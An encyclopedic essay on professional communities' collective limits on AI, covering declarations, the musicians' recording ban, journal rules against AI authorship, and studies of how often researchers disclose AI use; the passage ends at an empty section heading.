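# Professional communities and the limits they set on AI in their own work

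## What a collective line on AI is

A collective line on AI is a limit on the use of AI that a profession states or enforces as a group. These limits have become more common since 2023, when chatbots that could write a passable essay or legal brief came into wide use. Mathematicians have signed declarations about AI, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike partly over it, and journal editors have rewritten their rules for authors. Physicians, journalists and illustrators have argued about which parts of their work AI may take over.

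Most of these disputes concern large language models, programs that learn from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and can therefore write prose, computer code or mathematical proofs on request. Much of this text, called training data, is the published work of people whose jobs the models can partly do, so a profession may encounter AI both as a tool and as a product of its own past work.

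A collective line on AI differs from a law, a company policy and a personal refusal in who sets it. According to a law firm's note, MG+M's *Curb Your AI* (2026), Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued an AI company in May 2026 whose chatbot characters presented themselves as working in health care, accusing it of practising medicine unlawfully. Physicians may well approve, but the board's power comes from the state, and the company would have to answer the suit even if they did not. An employer sets company policy, so a newspaper publisher that tells its staff which chatbots they may use can drop the rule without asking them. A single member of a profession can also refuse to use AI. Peter Scholze, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2018, says in the University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, "I am pondering my mathematical ideas without use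 of AI". His personal line is stricter than the collective one in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a public statement he praises in the same piece, which does not call for a ban.

In July 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Kerala High Court in India barred the district judges below it from using generative tools for decisions or legal reasoning. This is a borderline case of a collective line, because judges made the rule for other judges but imposed it from above, much as an employer would.

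### Four forms

People sign a declaration in public, but no one can enforce it, and a signatory who ignores it risks at most some embarrassment among colleagues. Sixteen people drafted the Leiden Declaration after a conference in Leiden, in the Netherlands, and published it on 2 June 2026. More than 4,400 people have signed, including an associate professor at a Japanese medical school, so even membership of the group is loosely defined. A declaration can still supply wording to bodies with more power. The Leiden Declaration asks professional organisations to endorse it and add provisions of their own, and the International Mathematical Union, the world body for mathematics, has endorsed it.

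A professional guideline comes from an organisation that speaks for an occupation and explains to members how their duties apply to a new tool. The American Bar Association did this for lawyers in July 2024 with its Formal Opinion 512, which covers competence, confidentiality, communication with clients and candour towards courts. The association cannot punish lawyers, but the courts and disciplinary authorities of each state can, and a serious breach of the underlying duty may cost a lawyer their licence. Those duties already applied before the guideline was written. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts how, in 2023, a federal court in New York used a general rule about court filings to sanction the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing citations that a chatbot had invented. In an occupation without licences, a guideline is much closer to a declaration.

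A journal, conference or archive can also set conditions for accepting work. These publication rules bind everyone who submits, whether or not they belong to the profession. Editors enforce them by rejecting work that breaks the rules or, if the breach is discovered later, by retracting it. The usual example is journals' refusal to list an AI system as an author. Enforcement is limited because editors can act only on breaches that an author admits or a reader notices.

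The contract clause is the only form that needs employers' signatures. For the life of the agreement, it binds the union and the employers that signed, but no other companies. American screenwriters won clauses of this kind in 2023, including one that stops a studio from requiring a writer to use AI. If a studio breaks a clause, the union can take the case to an arbitrator, who may order the studio to pay.

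The form a group chooses depends a good deal on what it already controls. The word "profession" hides this because English speakers also use it as a polite synonym for a job, as Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick observe in *Professional Occupations and Organizations*. Lawyers and physicians need a licence, which can be revoked. Screenwriters don't need a licence, but their union can stop production. Research mathematicians mostly have neither means of controlling AI use, though they edit and referee their own journals.

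### Whom a line addresses

A group's demands depend on whom it is addressing. It can ask its own members to disclose their use of AI, and ask employers not to replace staff with it. It may want AI developers (the companies that build the models) to obtain training consent, meaning a maker's permission to train on a work. Governments can turn any of these demands into law. Members are the easiest to influence, because they want their colleagues to think well of them and often need those colleagues to sign a job application or a referee's report.

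A single text can address several groups. The Leiden Declaration makes separate recommendations for individual mathematicians, for mathematical organisations and not-for-profit research funders, for policymakers, and for commercial AI. The lists get shorter as the profession's power over the addressee shrinks, from eleven recommendations for individuals to eight for organisations and four short ones for policymakers. Universities, which employ most of the signatories, have no heading of their own. The section on commercial AI mostly explains why companies want mathematics. Its demand is addressed to "collaborations between mathematicians and industry", which it asks to meet the standards that mathematicians expect of one another. The Declaration concedes that mathematicians have far less standing in corporate decisions than in universities and public policy.

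### Jurisdiction, boundary-work and professional control

Sociologists had a vocabulary for such conflicts long before AI. The central term is jurisdiction, which Andrew Abbott developed in *The System of Professions* (1988) to describe the link between a profession and its work. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) describes Abbott's idea as the authority to define a task's standards, perform it and judge the result. Professions compete for jurisdiction, and one may take work from another, as psychotherapists did from the clergy, or two may agree to divide it, as lawyers and accountants did. A review of the book, also titled *The system of professions*, adds a case closely relevant to AI. Cataloguing was a skilled and rather esoteric practice, but once librarians had codified it, the work passed down to clerical staff. A profession that writes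 its knowledge down as explicit rules makes it easier for others to take over its work. The review also finds that the theory is better at showing where a contest will break out than at predicting who will win.

A profession's jurisdiction on paper can differ from its jurisdiction at work. Abbott's *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986) draws on complaints about unqualified people doing lawyers' work in England and two American states. The lawyers' main rivals were corporations in America and the state in Britain. American lawyers also negotiated national treaties with competitors such as collection agencies, insurance adjusters and accountants. They were proud of these treaties, but Abbott gave them little attention because his records suggested that practitioners ignored them. Abbott also noticed that a profession can lose work without a fight. In 1892 the president of the English Law Society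 complained that London merchants, tired of slow and costly litigation, had taken their disputes to their own arbitrators. Rules about who may practise law would not have stopped the merchants from leaving.

Boundary-work is the talk by which a profession defends or enlarges its territory. The term comes from Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, who noticed that scientists routinely separate science from other activities even though philosophers had failed to find a criterion for doing so. He argued that they do this by attributing to science selected characteristics that make a rival activity look like something else. His main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured to the Victorian public. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when he argued against the Church, which called national days of prayer over cattle plague and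 cholera, and he supported a proposal, never carried out, to test prayer on the mortality rate of a selected hospital. He stressed theory and the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake when he argued against engineers, who could point to the steam engine as proof of their usefulness. Both descriptions of science were fair, and he chose between them according to his opponent.

Gieryn follows the anthropologist Clifford Geertz in holding that a professional ideology can both advance its holders' interests and help them manage real conflicts in their role. A statement about the human essence of some craft may therefore do more than serve the profession's interests, and showing that it serves them does not settle whether it is true.

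Eliot Freidson, another American sociologist, argued in *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001) that professions should control their own work. The first two logics are the market, where customers decide what work gets done and how, and bureaucracy, where managers do. Under the third, the occupation itself decides who may do the work, how they train and what counts as doing it well. Freidson thought this was right for work that needs discretion and specialised knowledge, because neither customers nor managers can judge it properly, and because people in secure positions are freer to put quality ahead of profit. Economists had long objected that the same security lets a profession raise its prices and protect its incompetent members. Freidson accepted that professions abuse their monopolies but thought losing independent judgement was the greater danger. His argument depends on the premise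 that only trained practitioners can judge the work, which AI calls into question.

### The musicians' recording ban of 1942–44

The American Federation of Musicians, the union of instrumental players in the United States and Canada, drew a collective line against a machine eighty years before the screenwriters did. It had already lost an earlier fight over sound film. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953) reports that 22,000 of its members played in theatre pits in 1926, mostly to accompany silent films. A fifteen-man ensemble cost a theatre $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large house cost at most $15,000, and within a few years of sound film's arrival only about 5,000 of the jobs remained. The union responded with a publicity campaign. It bought space in 798 newspapers and founded a Music Defense League, which more than three million people joined by mailing in a coupon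 that committed them to nothing. The campaign was in effect a declaration, and Leiter credits it with slowing the losses somewhat, at a cost of nearly a million dollars.

Records were the next threat, since a radio station or jukebox could play a performance thousands of times when the players had been paid for it only once. James Petrillo, who became the union's president in 1940, thought this worse than ordinary mechanisation. The iceman had not built the refrigerator, he said, but a musician who recorded was making "the machine which destroys him". Mars (2016), the union's lawyer, quotes the speech with admiration in *The Silence Was Deafening*. He also describes an attempt to restrict records by labelling them for home use only, which failed when a court ruling in 1940 left stations free to play any record they had bought.

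So the union withheld the performances. To keep companies from finding music elsewhere, Petrillo first brought the famous soloists into the union and made RCA Victor stop recording the Boston Symphony, the last important non-union orchestra. From 1 August 1942 members made no commercial recordings, though they still played live on the radio and recorded for the armed forces. The ban was unpopular in wartime, and a Gallup poll found 73 per cent of the public in favour of legal action. The Department of Justice sued and lost. Petrillo later turned down both the National War Labor Board and President Roosevelt. The record companies relied on stockpiled recordings and unaccompanied singers until Decca gave in, in September 1943. Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944, by which time they feared losing their artists to Decca.

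The contracts, which eventually covered about 600 companies, set a fee on each record sold, from a quarter of a cent on the cheapest to five cents on a two-dollar disc. The money went into a union-controlled fund that paid musicians to give free concerts. Congress outlawed such direct payments in 1947, and after a second recording ban, in 1948, the companies agreed to pay an independent trustee instead. The successor fund was still subsidising concerts when Mars wrote.

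Accounts of the fund disagree about its worth. Jacobin's *When Musicians Went on Strike — and Won* (2022) calls it the country's largest employer of musicians for decades. Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), a critical view from inside the union's New York branch, objects that most recipients were part-timers who earned their living outside music, while recording musicians lost years of work and received none of the royalties. The early figures support the criticism. By Mars's figures, the first fund collected about $4.5 million and paid 45,000 musicians roughly $100 each, less than the 1946 union rate for three recording sessions.

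Petrillo's main dispute was with the radio stations, which had signed no agreement. Leiter judges that the union gave up its aim of keeping records off the air when it won the fund. It also gained no direct control over jukeboxes. In 1946 Congress passed the Lea Act, which curbed the union's power to make broadcasters hire players they did not want. By 1949 only 501 of more than 2,100 licensed AM stations employed musicians all year round, for a total of 2,450 staff jobs, and the number of jobs outside the networks kept falling. Nobody knows how many would have been lost without the ban. In 1951 the networks again refused to play fewer records or hire more staff musicians, but gave their existing staff musicians a 15 per cent pay rise.

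## Why journals do not accept AI as an author

In the winter of 2022–23, a few researchers listed ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released that November, as an author of their papers. Siobhan O'Connor's article on AI in nursing education, published in *Nurse Education in Practice*, listed it as a co-author. The journal later issued a correction, which balospe's online fact sheet *AI co-authorship precedents* quotes in part. O'Connor had learned that ChatGPT did not qualify as an author under the publisher's ethics policy, so the journal moved it to the acknowledgements and credited it with a substantial contribution.

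Journals had never needed rules on AI authorship, then wrote several in quick succession. In January 2023 *Nature* and *Science* announced that they would not accept an AI system as an author, but they differed over whether authors could use one. *Nature*'s publisher allowed it if the paper described the use, usually in its methods section. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, argued that authors should not use AI in preparing manuscripts. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, a review of the debate, places Thorp at one extreme and Jenkins and Lin, who thought an AI system could be an author if it had contributed enough, at the other. *Science* dropped its wider ban on using AI in November 2023. According to balospe's *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship*, its authors may now use AI if they declare it in the cover letter and in the paper, but they still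 cannot name it as an author.

Two bodies that advise journals made the rule against AI authors general. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which journals consult about misconduct, published its position in February 2023. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations reach more than 4,500 journals, followed in May. Both dates come from balospe's *b19 factsheet journal policy landscape*. COPE's main reason, given in *Authorship and AI tools*, is that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". COPE adds that a tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright.

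The ban is still in force in 2026, and some versions have become stricter. In January, ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors should neither list an AI system as an author nor cite one as an author, and authors, editors and reviewers should all disclose which AI tools they use and why. *Science* also refuses citations of sources that an AI tool wrote or co-wrote. Read literally, that rule would stop a paper in *Science* from citing a theorem whose listed author is an AI model, even if the paper depended on the theorem.

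### The accountability argument

The usual argument for these rules is that an author must be answerable for the work, and an AI system cannot be. Being answerable means approving the version to be published, correcting errors that come to light and facing sanctions if the work proves dishonest.

The ICMJE's definition of an author, in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, includes the same idea. Every author should have contributed substantially to the research, helped to draft the paper or revise it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity. The ICMJE does not count writing assistance alone as enough for authorship, so most chatbots in 2023 would not have qualified even if they could have been held accountable. Accountability is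 the deciding criterion only when an AI system has done work that would earn a person authorship, such as finding a proof.

An AI system may now be able to do some of what answering for a paper involves. A current model can respond to a referee's objection or repair a faulty step when asked. Editors of bioethics journals already granted in October 2023, in the *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, that an AI system might be able to explain how an article came about. But they held that it lacked moral responsibility, which only persons can have. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) reconsidered the question for systems that carry out research independently and reached the same conclusion for the same reason.

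This means that better models would not refute the argument, but only because it rests on a claim about who counts as a moral agent. The bioethics editors themselves raised the objection that this may seem to settle the matter by definition. A commenter makes a more practical version of the argument under *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post in Silicon Reckoner, the newsletter of Michael Harris, a Columbia mathematician who helped draft the Leiden Declaration. The commenter argues that accountability is meaningful only if it can affect whoever is held accountable. A scientist who invents data can lose a job and a reputation. A company can withdraw or retrain a faulty model, but the consequences then fall on the company, so if anyone has been held accountable for the error, it is the company.

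COPE's legal reason for excluding AI authors does not depend on any view of moral agency. It would no longer apply if a legislature gave AI systems legal personality, and it does not exclude companies, which can sign copyright licences.

### Authors who cannot vouch for the whole paper

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that an AI system cannot be answerable for a paper, but denies that scientists must be in order to count as authors. The paper in which the ATLAS collaboration reported the Higgs boson lists nearly three thousand people, none of whom could defend all of it. Particle physicists have often decided authorship by membership or hours. Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!* takes two examples from the historian Peter Galison. In 1988 the managers of a detector at Stanford decided that every physicist in the collaboration would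 be an author of every physics paper, and that the engineers would be added to the first. In 1994 another collaboration, DØ, required authors to work twelve hours a week on a list of tasks connected with the experiment.

Under the ICMJE's guidelines, authors need not be able to defend each other's work, but they should know which colleague is responsible for which part and have confidence in that colleague's integrity. A reader who finds an error can then be sure that someone on the author list can deal with it. If an AI system produced the faulty part, no one can answer for the error unless a person has taken responsibility for that part.

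Levy sees three options. Journals could drop responsibility as a condition of authorship, keep it and exclude AI, which would require substantially revising their practices for human authors, or make each author responsible only for their own intellectual contribution. The ICMJE's treatment of large groups already leans towards the third option, though its wording still makes every author responsible for the whole work.

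Dead authors are a harder case for the accountability argument. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, has one of the strictest definitions of authorship. Each author must be "an identifiable human being" who takes full responsibility for everything in the paper. Yet the ACM allows an author who met its criteria but died before publication to remain listed if the estate or next of kin agrees. This works because the surviving authors can still approve the final version, correct errors and face sanctions.

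Another commenter on Harris's post proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which the system is listed as a co-author and the human authors answer for the whole paper, as the ACM already requires of them. The parallel is imperfect, since a dead colleague did take on responsibility while alive, but the human authors would still be accountable for everything in the paper. The accountability argument rules out a paper whose only author is an AI system. Excluding an AI co-author requires the further premise that only those who can take the blame should get credit.

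### Proofs too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The formal proof came out the same day. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the ones before. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months.

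A person can still answer for some things about such a proof, because someone has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof adds no assumptions and that the checker accepted it. These are small jobs, and they probably satisfy the ICMJE's requirement about accuracy, but they don't enable anyone to explain why the theorem is true.

The Verona Declaration (2026), a statement on generative AI in computing research that appeared ten days before Alpöge's note, sets a higher standard. It calls for researchers to keep "epistemic control", the understanding and judgement needed to direct and critically assess their own work. A signatory who had only run the checker would have trouble taking responsibility for the proof under that standard, but might meet the ICMJE's standard as worded. The two texts differ on whether answering for a result includes understanding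 it. The accountability argument leaves that question open because it assumes that somebody has read the paper.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who attended the conference that led to the Declaration and did not sign it, draws a more radical conclusion in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*. He imagines an AI system that reads the literature, solves the problems it finds there and formalises its solutions, so that nobody seriously doubts them. Then, he writes, "there would be nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for." If the purpose of having an answerable author is to protect readers from error, a proof checker may protect them better than any author.

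But authors are responsible for more than correctness. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* holds human authors responsible for citing earlier work completely and accurately, and Lean cannot check whether a proof credits the people whose ideas it uses. OpenAI ran into this problem in August.

### OpenAI and Claude on the author line

In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The paper listed one author, "OpenAI". Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher there, explained that the result belonged to the whole company and that it would be wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, agreed in this case and compared the paper to the ATLAS one in *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026).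 He added that a published version should name everyone who had worked on the model, with at least one of them as the contact for legal matters. Anthropic soon announced a disproof of its own, and a commenter on Fortnow's post lightheartedly pointed out that Claude was now an author too.

The ICMJE accepts a group name as an author if the group identifies the members who can take credit and responsibility, so OpenAI could comply by naming them. The ACM does not accept collective authors, and Harris pointed out that OpenAI would have to name individuals to publish in ACM journals. A paper that listed Claude as an author would break both bodies' rules, even if Anthropic employees took responsibility for it.

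OpenAI defended its practice in August, when it released ten more results from an unreleased model. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, which its staff helped to write up and formalise. But it declines to name human authors because that "would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of genuine human intellectual work". One of the Leiden Declaration's authors, whom Harris quotes anonymously, called this "all responsibility and no credit" and considered it a clever political move.

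Within days, mathematicians tested the part of the offer about responsibility. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the company had effectively plagiarised him. The proof about how densely balls can fill a space of many dimensions used an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016, but presented it as new. A key step in another of the ten results, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute those ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. In its announcement, OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade.

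OpenAI changed that wording and promised small updates to the paper. A company can therefore do some of what an author must do under the accountability argument, and do it quickly. It is harder to sanction a company. OpenAI had released the paper itself, so no editor could retract it. When authors cannot agree on who belongs on a paper, the ICMJE refers them to the institution where the work took place, which is the company itself if the company is the author. OpenAI had also promised to answer for correctness, but Miller's complaint was about credit.

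Journals' authorship rules apply only to papers submitted to them, so companies can avoid the rules, at least for now, by releasing papers elsewhere. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI released, within hours of each other, proofs of a 1979 conjecture about the difficulty of computing certain algebraic expressions. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* links to both papers on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

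### Credit without responsibility

The Leiden Declaration keeps credit and responsibility together and reserves both for human mathematicians. *Nature* endorsed it in June 2026, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Leiden is gaining a reputation for hosting meetings on integrity in science* (2026). Most of the arguments so far, including COPE's two and the ICMJE's one, concern only responsibility. They explain why a paper needs somebody who can answer for it, and they would be equally valid if the AI system had supplied every idea.

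The case against crediting AI needs other reasons. One in the Declaration is that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". A proof by Claude draws on the work of the thousands of mathematicians whose papers were in its training data. Fortnow answers that scientists cite the people whose work they build on and do not make them co-authors. He seems right about the author line, but his answer assumes that someone can identify the people to cite, which is what the August complaints were about.

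Giovanni Mongardi raised a different worry about credit in a comment on a mathematics blog. The account theHigherGeometer (2026) shared the comment on the social network Mastodon in October. Everyone condemns a researcher who buys a finished paper, learns its content and rewrites it, but some people accept a researcher who puts a known question to a language model, understands the answer and writes it down. Mongardi thinks nobody could tell the two apart, and concludes that no one can claim authorship of results in a world where AI proves them. The objection is that the second researcher did not find the proof. It has nothing to do with accountability, since that researcher may be able to defend every line, correct every error and accept any penalty.

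Under the ICMJE's definition, a person who typed one prompt has probably not made a substantial contribution, and the system that found the proof cannot be accountable, so the paper has no author. The Leiden rule makes authors of people who may not have earned the credit. Anthropic's byline gives credit where the work was done but leaves open who is accountable for it, while OpenAI puts its own name on the paper and disclaims credit for the argument. Fortnow describes a smaller version of the problem, in which you write a paper by email with a student and then discover that the student was mostly pasting in replies from ChatGPT. He thinks the student should no longer be listed as an author, but that it would feel strange to call the paper yours alone.

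Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, signed the Leiden Declaration, and his comment on its *Signatories* page fully supports several of its points. He adds, however, that "it is already (!) unrealistic to only allow human authorship", without saying why. He is right about AI developers, who name whomever they like on papers they publish themselves. Journals have continued to refuse AI authors, and nothing yet suggests that they can't go on doing so. Gowers's objection goes further than Williamson's. He and Thomas Hales, known for a computer-checked proof about stacking spheres, consider an AI system the legitimate author of the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, and Hales gave this as one of his reasons for not endorsing the Declaration.

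Harris replies that logic cannot settle the matter, because authorship is a social convention and a community decides politically who counts as an author. His own test is intention. If a heap of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof, the heap would not be its author. He agrees that his personal test is beside the point, and that requiring authors to be human is a political proposal he supports.

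That seems the right way to treat credit, and it makes the answer depend on what credit is for. The Declaration connects it with merit. Universities use lists of papers to decide whom to hire and promote, and models are not candidates for these jobs. For that purpose human-only authorship is sensible, provided that the humans did enough to deserve the credit. But readers also use the author line to learn where a result came from, and OpenAI is right that a human name on a machine's proof would mislead them. To address this, the ICMJE has authors describe the AI's part elsewhere in the paper, so an accurate record of who did what depends on whether they disclose it.

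## Disclosure rules and whether authors follow them

Journals usually ask authors to disclose their use of AI in a short statement that names the tool and explains what they did with it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers the policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals, collected in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 let authors use AI if they disclosed it, 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could find, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more had adopted a disclosure rule, and bans were still rare.

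### What authors and reviewers must report

Of the journals with a disclosure rule, 96.8 per cent permit AI for writing and editing. Most ask authors to put the disclosure statement in the methods section, the acknowledgements or just before the references. A few ask for it in the cover letter or the submission form, which readers never see.

Views differ on whether authors need to disclose AI copy-editing. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, told authors and reviewers for 2026 to disclose their use of language models, but it threatened to reject papers only for extensive undisclosed use. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) thinks that authors often need not mention language editing, though he recommends doing so for openness.

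Authors who use AI to analyse data can report it in the methods section with their other software, but mathematics papers have no such section. Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, explains that mathematicians never needed one because they all worked the same way, by reading, walking, talking at a whiteboard and then writing up the results. De Bie, of Ghent University, advises authors to name the model, list the theorems or lemmas it worked on, say whether it explored, proved or reviewed them, and declare any funding or early access from AI companies. CTAN, the archive for the typesetting software that mathematicians use, now hosts Maximilian Kaipel's *mathAIdisclose*, a package that attaches each disclosure to a numbered lemma or theorem. Huiberts would still find this insufficient because, in her view, saying which lemmas a model proved assigns credit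 without describing a method. She wants a full section of about a page.

Reviewers work under tighter rules, partly because they handle other people's unpublished work. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for reviewers in 2026. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review if the service kept the submission private. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could require Policy A for their own papers, but any of them who also reviewed had to be willing to follow it too. ICML's *LLM Policy* explains that the organisers made the assignment partly random so that they could compare the results of the two policies.

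### Do the policies change anything?

He and Bu estimated how much AI-written text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025 in the journals they studied. They used a method from *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), in which Liang, Zhang and colleagues examined papers up to September 2024 and estimated that the share of AI-written text was up to 22 per cent in computer science and up to 9 per cent in mathematics. The method compares the word frequencies in a group of papers with those of human-written and AI-generated text, and finds the mixture of the two that fits best. He and Bu compared only adjectives. The method estimates a share for the whole group and cannot show that any one paper used AI.

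From 2023 the AI share rose at about the same rate in journals with and without policies, and three other ways of measuring it gave similar results. Nearly every policy allows AI writing, so there was little reason to expect less of it in journals with policies, and the similar rise does not show that authors were breaking the rules.

Of 75,172 full papers published since 2023, He and Bu found 76, or about 0.1 per cent, that disclosed the use of AI in writing. The rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, but in that quarter about forty papers showed signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. Two thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with AI policies. Since about 70 per cent of the journals had such policies, that is roughly what one would expect if the policies had no effect on disclosure, though 76 papers are too few to be sure.

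The study would have missed disclosures made in cover letters, because He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgements. They also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, and a paper can take many months to reach print, so some of the papers probably predate the rule they seem to break. Their own paper has a detailed disclosure, which lists three AI models used to classify policies and find other people's disclosures, and others used to polish the language.

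### How much text AI helps to write

Newer studies suggest AI use is far more common than this. For *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak examined 1.2 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. They took 379 words that had become unusually common since ChatGPT's release and used each word's 2018–2022 trend to estimate how often it would have appeared without AI.

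The researchers give the example of the word "these", which appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, against a projected 33 per cent. AI editing can add the word only to the 67 per cent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so to account for the extra 17 points, AI must have been used on at least 17/67 of all abstracts, or about 25 per cent. In general, if a share q of papers contains a word and a share h would have contained it anyway, AI has been used on at least (q − h)/(1 − h) of them. The researchers applied the formula to sets of words and kept the set that gave the highest reliable figure. For whole papers, this was 77 per cent in 2025 and 89 per cent in December.

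A paper counts towards these figures if AI left a trace anywhere in it, even through light editing. In passages of equal length, the December figure was 68 per cent for discussion sections but 32 per cent for methods. The 2025 estimate was 37 per cent for countries where most people speak English as a first language and 72 per cent for the rest, which suggests that many authors use AI to write in a foreign language.

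*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) estimates that 54 per cent of the 2025 papers it examined were written with AI, but only 0.81 per cent disclosed any use, or one for every 66 estimated to have used it. The study counted marker words, such as "these", in 207,111 papers from arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before peer review. It took the normal rate from papers written before 2020 and the AI-assisted rate from the 392 papers that disclosed using a model. The estimate is uncertain because no one can observe how often scientists would use these words today if chatbots did not exist, and the projection becomes less reliable the further it extends past 2022. People may also pick up words from AI without using it, or avoid words that would make them look as if they had. The estimate would be as high as 80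 per cent under another assumption about how language would have changed by itself, and it never fell below 36 per cent in the study's checks.

Almost all of those disclosures mention only grammar, clarity or language editing. An editor at the Open Journal of Astrophysics writes in a blog post, *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), that in his experience authors who declare AI use also understate it.

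Detectors, which judge individual texts, give lower figures. According to Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026), Richard She found that 12.4 per cent of the biomedical papers he analysed from 2025 contained at least one passage that Pangram, a commercial detector, classified as AI-written. In a test described in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it classified as human between 26.5 and 45.2 per cent of the abstracts that AI had rewritten, depending on the field. These misses explain only part of the gap between 12.4 and 77 per cent. Most of the rest is probably the difference between AI writing a passage and AI touching up a paper.

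Measuring only abstracts probably also understates AI use in papers. unslop (2026), which makes an AI detector, scored the full text of 12,750 arXiv papers and flagged about a third of the recent ones, using a threshold that only 0.4 per cent of papers from 2021 and 2022 crossed. It had found that a paper could score under 20 per cent on its abstract and over 70 per cent on its body.

### Mathematicians disclose more

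De Bie opened every new paper in two arXiv categories, classical analysis and representation theory, from 14 to 18 September 2026. Of the 152 papers, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics itself and eight only for language, typesetting or figures. Six stated that their authors had used no AI, and 85 had no statement. In total, 40 per cent of the papers acknowledged some use, compared with 0.1 per cent in He and Bu's sample. De Bie thinks the true share of papers that used AI is higher.

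He then wrote to all the papers' authors, about 300 people, asking them to add a statement or improve the one they had. He did this by hand, without AI, and it took so long that he gave up his plan to continue for a second week. By mid-October he had 33 replies, some of them AI-generated. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers, and some refused on principle to name the model they had used. One author reported that AI had found a link they had missed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. An arXiv editor promised to look into AI statements.

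Other counts suggest that disclosure in mathematics rose quickly during 2026. Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share on arXiv rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). De Bie's 40 per cent in September falls between the August and November figures, although he covered only two categories for one week. It is less clear what AI contributed. Abrishami found that 6 per cent of the August papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, while more than a third of De Bie's papers reported some mathematical use, a category that includes asking a model to check a proof.

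Timing explains part of the difference from other fields. The full-text papers in He and Bu's sample run only to early 2025, and disclosure has been increasing elsewhere too. Astronomers disclosed AI use in 175 papers in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, Abrishami found that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledged a language model.

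But mathematicians also have a different kind of help to disclose. An astronomer who has had a model tidy up some sentences may see nothing worth reporting, whereas a mathematician who took the key idea of a proof from a model without saying so would be taking credit for an idea that wasn't theirs. Mathematicians may also risk less by admitting it, because a correct proof is still correct if a machine found it, while readers of a medical paper have to trust its authors about data they cannot check.

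Detectors would miss most of this use. In August 2026 the detector in *SnapJudge* (2026) flagged 17.6 per cent of proofs sampled from arXiv, including some from outside mathematics, with almost no false alarms on papers from before ChatGPT. That is a smaller share than the 25 per cent of mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI in the same month. If a mathematician takes an argument from a model and writes it up unaided, disclosure is the only evidence a reader will have of the model's role.

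The Leiden Declaration, which calls for full disclosure, appeared in June, between Abrishami's two measurements. It may have helped, but models also became much better at proofs over the same months, and nobody has separated the two effects.

### The disclosure penalty

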